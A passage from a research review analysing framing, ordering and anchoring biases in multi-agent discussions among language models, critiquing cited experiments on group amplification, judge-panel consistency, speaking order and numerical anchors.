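Erisken and colleagues conclude that groups remain sensitive to inversion, much as single models do. They did not test whether the difference between the wordings was larger in groups, but their appendix compares single models with groups separately for each wording, which gives a partial answer. The table covers groups made up of six different models. The effect size r is 0 if discussion makes no difference to the answers. The last column divides the reported Mann-Whitney statistic by the number of pairs of one solo and one group answer.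 This assumes that the statistic counts the pairs in which the solo answer is higher, with ties counting as half.

| Statements | Wording | Effect of discussion (r) | Solo answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | Original | 0.42 | 76% |
| Instrumental harm | Inverted | 0.00 | 50% |
| Impartial beneficence | Original | 0.15 | 41% |
| Impartial beneficence | Inverted | 0.11 | 56% |

On this reading, discussion made the mixed groups more opposed to instrumental harm under the original wording and left their answers to the inverted wording unchanged. Single models already scored low on the original statements, and inversion seems to have raised most models' scores. The difference between the wordings therefore probably widened in the groups, which would be amplification. For impartial beneficence, discussion raised scores under the original wording and lowered them under the inverted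 one. This could have widened or narrowed the difference, depending on which wording had the higher scores before discussion, which varied between models.

The evidence for amplification is still weak. The test treats the six answers from a group as independent, although the agents had been reading one another for four rounds, so it overstates the certainty of the result. And if the two statements are not equivalent, a wider difference between them might reflect a clearer moral position instead of greater sensitivity to wording. If a group became convinced that causing pain and neglecting suffering are both wrong, its answers to the two statements would move further apart without becoming less consistent.

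Groups of identical models provide little evidence about wording effects. Discussion had only a small effect on most of them (r of 0.12 or less), but these tests pooled original and inverted statements, so opposite shifts could have cancelled out. The exception was Llama, whose groups hardly differed from isolated copies on the original statements (r = 0.01) but differed clearly on the inverted ones (r = 0.32). However, only about 40% of the Llama groups' planned answers entered this analysis, compared with more than three quarters of those from isolated copies. Many of the rest were off topic, such as replies that the group had already agreed. The apparent effect of discussion could therefore partly reflect which answers remained.

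### The epidemic problem in groups

The largest group experiment, reported in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (November 2026), used a version of the epidemic problem. It recreated the human groups studied by Kertzer and colleagues, in which discussion had not reduced the framing effect. GPT-4o played every participant, with personas drawn from the human survey. The decision was the median of the members' private answers after the discussion in the 406 peer groups, and the leader's answer in the 365 hierarchical groups.

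The loss wording increased risky choices among individual agents, in peer groups and in hierarchical groups. The paper shows these three effects on a chart, with confidence intervals, but does not print their sizes. It does establish that discussion failed to eliminate the framing effect. Whether discussion changed its size is a different question, which the researchers acknowledge would need an interaction test. Such a test fits all the data at once:

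P(risky) = a + b × Loss + c × Group + d × Loss × Group

Loss is 1 under the loss wording and 0 under the gain wording. Group is 1 for a group and 0 for an individual. The framing effect is b in individuals and b + d in groups. If b is positive, a positive d means that groups amplify the effect, and a negative d means that they dampen it.

Three separate tests can each show that a framing effect exists without giving reliable information about d. Suppose 760 individuals and 406 groups are split evenly between the wordings, and the loss wording raises risky choices from 40% to 70% among individuals and from 35% to 75% among groups. The effects of 30 and 40 points are both far too large to be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval for their difference runs from about −1 to 21 points. These results would be compatible with no amplification, or with an effect two thirds larger in groups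 than in individuals.

The answer can also depend on the scale. In Chandramouli and Gernand's card experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash's framing effect fell from 27 percentage points with no cards to 7 with four. On the log-odds scale, which treats a move from 90% to 99% as larger than one from 50% to 70%, the effect was about −2.1 in both conditions. The cards had pushed the model so close to always choosing the safe option that the wording had little room to change its choices. The smaller difference in percentage points benefits someone who relies on the decisions, but it does not show that the model had become less sensitive to the wording.

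Even a significant interaction in the GPT-4o experiment would be hard to attribute to discussion, because the individual agents answered directly while the group members had to give reasons for their final choices. Ge and colleagues found that asking for an explanation changed the choices of every model they tested, and that it changed those of conversational models the most. A better control would have been GPT-4o agents that wrote down their reasons without a discussion.

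The experiment also has no baseline in which the agents vote independently. When there are two programmes to choose from, the median of an odd number of answers is the same as a majority vote. Because the agents rarely changed their positions, the decision rule alone could produce a larger effect in peer groups than in hierarchical ones.

The agents seem to have made little use of the opportunity to compare descriptions. The researchers summarise one peer discussion under the "saved" wording, in which four of five agents favoured the sure programme throughout. The agents argued for seven rounds about certainty, responsibility and the chance of saving everyone, but in the summary none of them restates 200 survivors as 400 deaths.

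Group members' private answers also remained divided. The average variance within peer groups was 0.203, where 0 means unanimity and a group of four split three to one would score 0.25. For matched human groups it was 0.130, though people who believed their group had agreed reported the group's decision instead of their own. Personas may have kept the agents from agreeing, so these results might not apply to groups of copies without personas, which have less reason to disagree.

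### Shifts that occur under any wording

Groups can judge differently from single models without being more or less sensitive to wording. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of six models discuss moral dilemmas in pairs and groups of three. After six rounds of discussion, each agent reflected privately and rated how acceptable the proposed action was. In personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups as in single models. The increase appeared in all six models, though GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

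This is a general shift, which corresponds to c in the equation above, not d. Suppose a single model rates an action 3 under one wording and 4 under another. If a group rates it 4 and 5, the group is more utilitarian, but the difference between the wordings is still one point. If the group's ratings are 3 and 5, the difference has doubled. Keshmirian and colleagues used one wording for each dilemma, so their results cannot distinguish these cases.

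Their statistical analysis tests whether the effect of being in a group differs between personal and impersonal dilemmas, which is the kind of interaction the framing experiments lack. But pushing someone and flipping a switch are different acts, so a person can judge them differently without being inconsistent. If the two kinds of dilemma were replaced with two equivalent descriptions of the same act, the same analysis would measure whether groups amplify the framing effect.

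An experimenter who tested only one wording could easily mistake a general shift for a framing effect. If groups choose the gamble more often than individuals under the loss wording, discussion may seem to have strengthened the effect of the loss wording, but the groups may simply take more risks under every wording. The experimenter could also mistake a group effect that occurs only under the tested wording for a general change in attitude to risk.

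The mixed groups in Erisken and colleagues' experiment seem to have become less willing to accept instrumental harm under the original wording, whereas Keshmirian and colleagues' groups became more willing in personal dilemmas. Under the inverted wording, the mixed groups hardly changed. The two experiments used different models, dilemmas and instructions, so there is no single explanation for the disagreement. But the disagreement makes a universal utilitarian shift in groups unlikely, and at least one of the shifts depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

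### When the wording changes the question

Some experiments presented as framing tests change more than the wording. *Framing the commons*, from 2026, analysed eight discussions among AI agents about water use in an agricultural river basin. In seven, the agents supported the policy with few restrictions, even when the prompt clearly described droughts, crop losses and rising prices. The whole group supported the more protective policy only when the framing centred on responsibility for the long-term health of the basin.

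Telling agents that they are responsible for the basin's future gives them a reason to restrict water use, so it did more than reword the problem. The role descriptions and the presentation of the information also varied between discussions. With one discussion per scenario, chance is another plausible explanation. If every group had a one-in-eight probability of choosing the protective policy whatever the framing, exactly one of the eight would do so 39% of the time. The study also had no comparison with agents deciding alone. The results suggest that assigned responsibilities may influence a group more than additional facts do, which would be worth testing with many runs of each version.

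Leading questions are another common case in which two wordings are not equivalent. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, asked models for evidence supporting the claim that small doses of the flavouring MSG are harmful, or for evidence challenging it. These are different requests, and a one-sided answer to either may be what the user wants. But such phrasing also changed the models' accuracy on factual questions, where the correct answer should not depend on what the user seems to expect.

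Kim and Torr's explanation for this applies to equivalent frames too. They treat a model's answer z to a prompt x as a mixture over hidden interpretations θ:

P(z | x) = ∫ P(z | x, θ) P(θ | x) dθ

A slanted prompt changes P(θ | x), the weight a model gives each interpretation. Copies of a model that read the same prompt all shift in the same way, so adding copies does not average out the shift. Kim and Torr argue that such agents reinforce one another in debate, and that a majority can settle on a systematically wrong answer.

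The argument explains why the members of a group share a slant, but not why discussion would strengthen it. Copies with the same slant could still correct one another if one of them adopted a less likely interpretation and argued for it well. An experiment could test this by giving all the agents in some groups the same wording and splitting two equivalent wordings among the agents in other groups, as Yaniv did with people. Having the agents also vote independently under each arrangement would distinguish the effect of discussion from that of opposite slants cancelling out.

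## The order of options and of speakers

A group's discussion involves three kinds of order. The question lists its options in some order, such as the sure programme before the gamble. The software pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt in some order. If agents take turns, who speaks first changes what every later agent reads and so what it says.

Only the order of the options can affect a model that answers alone, and discussion can amplify or dampen that existing effect. The other two effects arise from discussion. An independent vote, for example, cannot depend on speaking order. All three differ from the agenda effects described earlier, in which the order of votes changes the outcome without changing anyone's opinion.

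### Swapping the answers that a panel compares

The most detailed test of option order is in *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where models grade two answers to the same question. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the higher-scoring answer wins. In the debate version, a second agent, the critic, criticises the judge's scores and reasons and gives its own scores. The judge then keeps or revises its verdict. The judge's verdict after three such rounds is the group's decision, and its verdict before the critic joins in is the single-model baseline.

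The researchers then swapped the two answers in every agent's prompt and ran the debate again. They measured the consistency rate:

CR = (1/N) Σ 1[y_i = y_i′]

y_i is the verdict on item i in the original order, and y_i′ is the verdict after the swap. The bracket equals 1 if the verdicts agree and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of items. The flip rate is 1 − CR.

One set had 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a collection of 30 models' answers to 80 questions in eight categories. The other had 439 pairs from CALM-Alignment, each with a human preference. The table gives the consistency rate on MT-Bench when the judge was R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model.

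| Critic | Judge alone | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Copy of the judge | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |

With DeepSeek-V3 as critic, the flip rate rose from 23% to 41% in one round and was still 38% after two more. Larger judges also became less consistent. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, its consistency fell from 0.821 to 0.715 after the first round.

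Ma and colleagues applied the same measure to three other changes. To test for verbosity bias, they replaced the second answer with a longer version meant to be no better. To test for bandwagon bias, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that most people favour one of the answers. For the third change, they told the agents to reason through the task before judging. The table gives the average change in consistency relative to a single judge, in percentage points. The debate column covers the first round of nine pairings of judge and critic on both sets of items. The other column covers the meta-judge, an arrangement without debate that is discussed below.

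| Change to the prompt | Debate | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Longer second answer | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Claim about majority opinion | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Instruction to reason first | −11.1 | −2.0 |

The first round of debate lowered consistency in all 72 combinations of pairing, item set and change. Later rounds made little difference, apart from a small recovery in the bandwagon test.

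### Stronger bias or less stable verdicts

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But the critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree with the judge, which could lower consistency even without position bias. Suppose a judge initially prefers the same answer in both orders, and a critic arguing for the other answer persuades it to switch in one debate in five, regardless of order. The two verdicts match only if the judge keeps its answer both times or switches both times, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Consistency therefore falls from 1 to 0.68.

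The same calculation can account for the largest drop in the first table. If the Qwen judge starts with a consistency of 0.772 and gives way in one debate in five, its consistency falls to about 0.60, close to the observed 0.594. The calculation ignores ties and assumes that the judge gives way at random, but it shows how little persuasion could produce a drop of this size.

The consistency rate also doesn't distinguish a preference for one position from instability. Leaving ties aside, a judge that changes its verdict when the answers are swapped has picked the same position twice. If it favours the first position, it will have picked that one in most of these cases, whereas if its verdicts are merely unstable, it will have picked each position about equally often. Counting the cases separately for each position would have distinguished the two explanations.

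Ma and colleagues also do not report how often the verdict changes when the same debate runs twice on an unchanged prompt. They set the temperature to 0.01 and fixed the random seeds, so reruns probably varied little. But one different word in the first judgment can lead to a different argument two messages later. A more informative control than a rerun would therefore be to make a trivial change to the prompt, such as adding a blank line, and count how many verdicts change.

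The test with the instruction to reason first comes closest to such a control. The instruction favours neither answer, yet debate lowered consistency more in this test than in any other. This suggests that debate made the verdicts more sensitive to prompt changes in general, rather than strengthening a bias towards the first or second position. The practical problem remains for anyone who relies on the panel, because swapping the answers changes more decisions after a debate than before it.

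The researchers also tried a critic without position bias. A language model normally processes each token using only the tokens before it, so its processing of the second answer depends on the first, but not the reverse. A method called PINE lets the tokens of each answer draw on the other answer too, and orders the answers by their importance to the model instead of their position in the prompt. Swapping the answers then doesn't change how the critic processes them.

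GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench was 0.793 when it judged alone. With the PINE critic, its consistency rose to 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three, but with a copy of GPT-4o-mini as critic, it fell to 0.648. Llama 3.3 70B ended at 0.821 with the PINE critic, close to the 0.814 it reached alone.

If encouraging disagreement had alone caused the earlier drops, the PINE critic should also have lowered consistency. A critic that makes the same case in both orders may persuade the judge both times or neither time, so the two verdicts agree. However, PINE ran on an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which may have argued less persuasively or disagreed less often. The experiment therefore suggests that the critic's sensitivity to order matters, but does not establish how much it contributed to the earlier drops.

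### Judges who do not debate

In the meta-judge arrangement, two to four models judge the pair separately. Another model, the meta-judge, reads their judgments and either selects the best one or writes its own. Ma and colleagues shuffled the judgments in its prompt so that their order would not consistently favour one judge.

Swapping the answers affected this arrangement no more than it affected a single judge. With four judges in the pool and GPT-4o-mini writing the final verdict, consistency on CALM-Alignment rose from 0.793 to 0.854. Pools of two were about 2 points less consistent than a single judge on average over all four changes, while pools of three or four showed no significant loss.

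Much of this resistance probably arises because the judges work separately. Nobody tells a judge in the pool that its verdict is wrong or instructs the meta-judge to disagree. Models in a mixed pool can also favour different positions, so their errors may partly cancel. The experiment cannot tell these causes apart, because debate and meta-judging differed in the number of models as well as in the instructions.

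The arrangement resembles an independent vote counted by a model. It is unclear whether the meta-judge adds anything, since the researchers did not compare it with a majority vote of the same judges. Adding the PINE model to the pool did not considerably improve the results. When the meta-judge had to select one judgment, it chose PINE's less often than chance would predict, so it seems not to have identified the judge that was unaffected by order.

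A panel could make its vote independent of the order in which the user lists the answers by having half the judges read them in one order and half in the other. This would work even if no judge recognised that the two orders present the same choice. Splitting the "saved" and "die" wordings among the members made a group invariant in the same way.

### The order in which agents read one another

In a simultaneous debate, all agents give their first answers at the same time, but the software still has to list those answers in some order in each agent's next prompt. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this order matters by running debates with ten copies of a model and listing the agents with correct answers first, last or in no particular order.

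Compared with the ordinary arrangement, putting the correct answers last raised accuracy on logical deduction puzzles from 41.2% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 70.4% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was smaller in more capable models. GPT-4o-mini improved from 87.2% to 90.4%, and Qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%. Some of these models had little room to improve, but Qwen-plus still gained only 4.4 points on a harder set of geometry questions.

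Another experiment separated the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its quality. For each of three puzzles, the researchers collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers with their reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B then read all 80 and answered the puzzle itself, 50 times for each arrangement of the answers. The table shows how often it was right.

| Puzzle | Correct answers first, incorrect last | Incorrect answers first, correct last | Alternating |
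|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of seven vehicles | 0% | 94% | 56% |
| Prices of seven fruits | 4% | 100% | 44% |
| Places of seven books | 2% | 78% | 14% |

The model read the same 80 answers each time, so only their order can explain the differences. Ten incorrect answers also cut accuracy, even when they came after 40 correct ones. It fell to about half in the puzzles about vehicles and fruits, and to 20% in the one about books.

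In the vehicle puzzle, the effect also appeared with very short lists. This matters because few panels have 80 members, and a small model may lose track of the beginning of such a long prompt. When the model read one correct answer followed by one incorrect one, it was right 6% of the time. With two of each, alternating and ending on an incorrect one, it was right 4% of the time. The even split gave it no majority to follow, and it nearly always adopted the answer it had read last.

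Developers do not normally know which answers are correct, so Zhang and colleagues propose ranking each answer by how many other agents share it and placing the most popular one last. This raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points, though usually by less than 4. In a framing test, the method could do harm, because if the "saved" wording has made the sure programme the most popular first answer, placing that answer last could let the wording influence the decision again.

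Shuffling the list is safer because it keeps any one agent from having a permanent advantage, but an individual decision can still depend on the order. In the experiments, a random order gave about the same accuracy as a fixed one, as expected when the correct answers have no regular place in either.

### Who speaks first

Changing the speaking order, unlike relisting finished answers, changes the answers themselves. The September 2026 paper *When Order Matters* isolates this effect in groups of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The stronger model speaks either first or last in every round, and the majority decides. The tests covered ten pairs of models, such as GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, and 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

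The researchers measured influence on questions where the two models had given different answers when tested alone. If the group ended with one of these answers, they credited the model that had given it. About 45% of the questions qualified. The stronger model prevailed in 79.84% of these disagreements when it spoke first and in 58.83% when it spoke last. It prevailed more often when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of benchmark and model pair.

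Accuracy changed much less, from 68.78% with the stronger model first to 66.43% with it last. The 21-point change applied to 45% of the questions, so about 9 in 100 decisions moved, on balance, from one side's answer to the other's. Many of these moves did not affect accuracy, because the stronger model was sometimes wrong and both models could be wrong at once. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would have missed most of the order effect.

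One transcript shows how a late speaker can lose its influence. The question was which measurement engineers use to choose the profile of a machine key, the small part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Answering alone, the stronger model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. After reading two weaker agents who both chose the thickness of the key, it agreed with them at once and never mentioned its own answer, so the other agents had no argument for the shaft's diameter to consider.

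The design in this example also has a weakness, because a stronger agent that speaks last faces two agents who usually agree. Its loss of influence therefore reflects both its late turn and pressure from a majority. Placing it between the two weaker agents would have helped to separate these causes. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), a simulation study of incivility in debates, avoids this problem because its debates have only two agents. The agent that spoke first won significantly more often than chance, regardless of the model or the side it argued.

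The first-speaker advantage was 36 points on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines, but only 8 points on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems. This is possibly because a late speaker can prove an algebraic result to the others, but can give them little to check on a question of specialised knowledge. The epidemic problem has no provable answer, so the order of speakers could matter a good deal there, though these experiments did not test this.

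The advantage was also larger when the two models were closer in ability. It grew by about 4 points for every 10-point decrease in the gap between their solo accuracies. Most debate designs use copies of one model, which have no gap, so their first speakers may have more influence than the average of 21 points suggests. This is an extrapolation, because every group in the experiment contained a weaker and a stronger model.

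### Making the late speaker more stubborn

The researchers tried to restore the stronger model's influence by changing its personality prompt. In groups where it spoke last, they told it to be low in agreeableness, which meant challenging flaws in the others' reasoning and not changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. Its influence rose by 9.55 points and the group's accuracy by 1.64 points. In the debate about the machine key, the less agreeable version defended its answer, and both weaker agents adopted that answer in the next round.

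Telling the agent to be highly agreeable reduced its influence by 11.07 points and accuracy by 5.13. Prompts about extraversion changed the length of the agents' explanations but had no consistent effect on which agent prevailed.

Giving the stronger model more influence did not always improve accuracy. When the researchers also made the weaker agents highly agreeable, the stronger model's influence rose further, from 68.38% to 71.43%, but accuracy fell from 68.08% to 67.23%. The weaker agents evidently contributed something useful, which the group lost when they agreed too easily.

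It is unclear whether stubbornness makes a group less dependent on speaking order, because *When Order Matters* tested the personality prompts only with the stronger model last. If a stubborn model would also have gained 10 points when speaking first, the difference between the two orders would be as large as before. The developer must also know which agent to make stubborn, and has no reason to choose one over another when identical copies weigh two evenly matched programmes.

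### How speaking first and appearing last can both help

A habit of following the most recent message can produce both of these results, even though the first speaker has more influence in one protocol and the last answer in the list has more in the other. Suppose three agents discuss the epidemic problem for one round. Alone, one would choose the sure programme and the other two would choose the gamble. Before answering, each agent has a 60% chance of adopting the most recent view it has read, and otherwise keeps its own.

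If the supporter of the sure programme speaks first, the second agent has read only that one message and adopts the supporter's view 60% of the time, which gives the sure programme a majority. If the second agent stays with the gamble, so does the third, because the last message it read agrees with its own view. The sure programme therefore wins 60% of the time. If the supporter speaks second, it wins 24% of the time. If the supporter speaks last, it never wins, because the other two agents have already chosen the gamble.

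In another arrangement, all three write their answers separately before they read and revise them. If the software lists the supporter's answer last, the other two read it just before they revise, and the sure programme wins 55% of the time. If the software lists it first, the other two read an argument for the gamble last, and the sure programme never wins.

| Place of the sure programme's supporter | Speaking in turn | Answering first, then reading a list |
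|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0% |
| Last | 0% | 55% |

In both protocols, the agents favor the message they read most recently. When agents speak in turn, the first speaker benefits because the second agent has just read its message and may repeat it to the third. In the simultaneous protocol, being listed early has no such benefit, because the other agents wrote their answers before reading that message.

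Real agents probably do not follow such a simple rule. They may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given, and the majority may influence them as well as the latest message. Neither study ran both protocols on the same models and questions. Researchers could test the explanation by recording a turn-taking debate and showing its messages to new agents in a different order. If those agents favour whichever message comes last, while the first speaker still prevails in live debates, then recency and the first-speaker advantage coexist.

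The explanation also implies that the decision rule matters. A judge that reads a finished transcript is like an agent reading a list, so it might give the last speaker more weight than a vote among the debaters would.

### When the speaking order matters less

A longer debate may weaken the first speaker's advantage. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of Llama 3.2 the personas of a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated party. The agents made opening statements, argued for ten rounds and made closing statements. A small model, Mistral 7B, rated the attitude in each contribution from 1 to 7. The researchers tested all six speaking orders.

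Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on the agents' average attitudes in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and early rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican agent spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

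The effect may have faded without the agents correcting for it. In other debates run by Bandaru and colleagues, Republican agents drifted towards the Democrats' positions, and they shifted further when told that the debate was about to end. If the underlying model pulls every debate towards the same position, the first speaker's effect will disappear whatever the agents say. The agents also made no joint decision. A panel that votes after two or three rounds could decide while the first speaker's influence is still strong.

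Speaking first can also change a discussion without making its outcome better or worse. In *CalBench* (2026), agents with private calendars negotiate meeting times. First speakers revealed more private information than later ones, with an average privacy loss of 4.71 against 3.78 on the benchmark's scale, but the cost of the resulting schedules showed no comparable difference.

In logic-puzzle experiments, Wu and colleagues found that "debate order" made no significant difference. They use the term for the order in which agents discuss the characters in a puzzle, not the order in which the agents speak. Each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either, and the agents settle one character's role before moving on to the next, so an early mistake could mislead them about later characters.

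Wu and colleagues compared a fixed sequence of characters with one that the agents chose together. The share of roles identified correctly differed by an estimated 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9 points, which is compatible with no effect and also with one of about 7 points. They did not compare two fixed sequences, such as one and its reverse, so a particular order could still have mattered. In logic puzzles, agents can also detect an early mistake when it leads to a contradiction, a check they lack when choosing between two defensible programmes.

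## Numerical anchors and opening positions

An early number can enter a group's discussion in three ways. It can appear in the question that every member reads, one member can introduce it, or a member can produce it as its own first answer and then stick to it. Averaging the members' opinions helps against a misleading number that only one member has seen, but not against one that all of them have seen.

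### Measuring the pull of an anchor

The usual measure is the anchoring index, which compares how far estimates move with how far the anchor moves:

index = (E_high − E_low) / (A_high − A_low)

The anchoring index is (E_high − E_low) / (A_high − A_low), where A_high and A_low are the two anchors and E_high and E_low are the typical estimates that follow them. The index is 0 if the anchor has no influence and 1 if estimates move as far as the anchor does. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, so the index is 20/55, or 0.36.

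Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, put similar questions to six small models, the newest from early 2024. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average, which avoids the random variation between runs that sampling produces. When asked what share of United Nations members are Asian countries, Gemma 2B averaged 36.0% after the anchor 10 and 51.4% after 65. Its index on this question is 15.4/55, or 0.28.

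The typical effect across the six models was 7.17 points, an index of 0.13, but this figure depends on how one summarises the answers. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the difference between each model's median estimates after the two anchors. Llama 2 7B moved by only 5.4 points on this measure, although the higher anchor raised its estimate by 46 points on one question and lowered it by 6 on another. Averaging the differences question by question instead gives an effect of 15 points for Llama and 13 for the typical model, an index of 0.24.

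### How strongly single models anchor

Early experiments found anchoring in almost every test, but the anchors often carried real information. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o forecasting questions with a high or a low hint. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answers were higher with the high hint. But one pair of hints, for a question about Tesla's share price, was the highest and lowest price from the previous Tuesday, which a sensible forecaster might also use.

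Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, set each anchor to the true value either multiplied or divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed it to an unrelated random-number generator. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms so that large and small quantities could be compared. The average index was small for GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, but about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, which almost copied the anchor.

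The newer models' low scores may reflect knowledge more than resistance to anchors, because the questions had factual answers. Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash after a pilot that checked whether models already knew the answers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that resistance to an anchor depends more on a model's confidence than on its accuracy. Models can resist an anchor when they are confident in a wrong answer, and follow one when they are right but unsure.

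Recent models do follow numbers in the prompt on other tasks. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), the prompt sometimes included a false count of the errors in a passage. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the stated count closely, while two Gemini models tended to report too few errors regardless of it. A count in the instructions looks like information from someone who knows the passage, so following it is more reasonable than following a random number.

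Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found anchoring in all seven models tested, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The anchor moved their choices by 16% of the answer scale on average, or about 1.6 steps on a scale with eleven options. Letting the models reason longer did not reduce the effect. Telling them to restate every number in the prompt reduced it slightly on all five test questions, though five are too few to rule out chance.

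Measured anchoring can also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model, the system prompt, the question, the anchor's distance, how the prompt presented the anchor and how outliers were treated. The anchoring index ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor. An index from one study therefore cannot serve as the single-model baseline for a group in another study.

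### An anchor that every member reads

Suppose a question with a misleading number goes to every member of a group. Agent i's first estimate is then

x_i = θ + b + ε_i

where θ is the true value, b is the shift that the anchor causes in every agent, and ε_i is the agent's own random error. As with a shared frame, averaging reduces only the random errors, so the average of an independent vote has the same anchoring index as a single model.

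There may be little random error to remove. Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o a relevant fact but no high or low hint, at a temperature of 0.8. In 78 of 108 tests, the models gave virtually the same number in all 30 runs.

Discussion does not help either if it only changes how much weight each opinion gets. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a group's final estimate as a weighted sum of the first estimates, with weights q_i that add up to 1. Putting the anchored estimates into this sum gives

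group estimate = θ + b + Σ q_i ε_i

The shift b is the same whoever dominates the discussion and however long it lasts. Discussion can change b only if it does more than reweight the first estimates. One agent might recall a fact that the others had overlooked, which would reduce the shift. Agents might also take one another's anchored estimates as independent confirmation of the anchor, which could increase it.

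Reweighting does matter when some members are more susceptible than others. For a group of one Qwen3-8B and two copies of gpt-oss-120b, with the indices that Jhang measured, equal weights would give a group index of about 0.34. The index would be 0.77 if Qwen3-8B had 80% of the influence and 0.04 if it had none.

No published experiment appears to give the same numerical anchor to both single models and discussing groups, so it is unknown whether discussion reduces or increases the effect of a shared anchor. The single-model results indicate how far off the members' first estimates are likely to be, but not whether any member will question the anchor during discussion. Experiments on opening positions show how opinions spread between agents, but their agents did not all start with the same misleading number.

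Asking one model for several estimates is a partial substitute for an independent vote, with mixed results. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates in a single reply, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. The estimates are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context.

Lou and Sun found that asking models to reason step by step, to reflect or to ignore the hint was not enough to remove anchoring. They recommend collecting hints from several angles so that no single one dominates. A group could do this by giving its members different anchors. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), some participants' first estimates were too high and others' too low, so their errors partly cancelled. A group's remaining average error predicted its members' later errors better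 than their own first errors did. The anchors would therefore have to be well balanced, because any remaining bias could persist through the discussion.

### A number that one member introduces

If only one member has seen the anchor, the group's shift is that member's weight multiplied by b. In a group of six with equal weights, a member's error of 60 becomes a group error of 10. If the anchored member has half the weight, the group error is 30.

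A price negotiation is a small-scale version of this, because one agent's opening number reaches the other only through their conversation. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents bargain over 161 items from online advertisements. Telling the seller to open above its target price raised the final price for all four models that bargained against copies of themselves: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

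In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, a GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When instructed to open high, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, for an anchoring index of 1.5. This is only one example, but the larger rise in the final price suggests that the instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder later on. A buyer can also infer something from a high opening price about what the seller will accept, so paying more in response is not necessarily a mistake.

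Takenami and colleagues then replaced the buyer with a reasoning model. The table shows how much the high opening worsened the buyer's result, on a scale where 1 means buying at its target price and 0 means paying the highest price it should accept.

| Buyer | Not warned | Warned about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

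For the apartment, the difference between Qwen2.5 and QwQ without a warning would be worth about $110. But o1 did no better than GPT-4o until it was told about the tactic. QwQ also got better prices than Qwen2.5 when the seller was not instructed to open high, so it may bargain harder in general. Given Kraishan's finding that longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring, these negotiations are not good evidence that reasoning protects a group's numerical estimates.

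In discussions of opinions, agents may move towards a position because someone opened with it, because their partner holds it now, or because the model favours it anyway. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated these causes in conversations between two agents. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.1 8B, on twelve topics such as climate change and whether pizza is better than sushi. Opinions ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Leaving out the gradual fading of each effect, their equation for the change in an agent's opinion x is

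Δx = α(x_partner − x) + β_topic(m − x) + β_agree(2 − x) + β_anchor(x_first − x)

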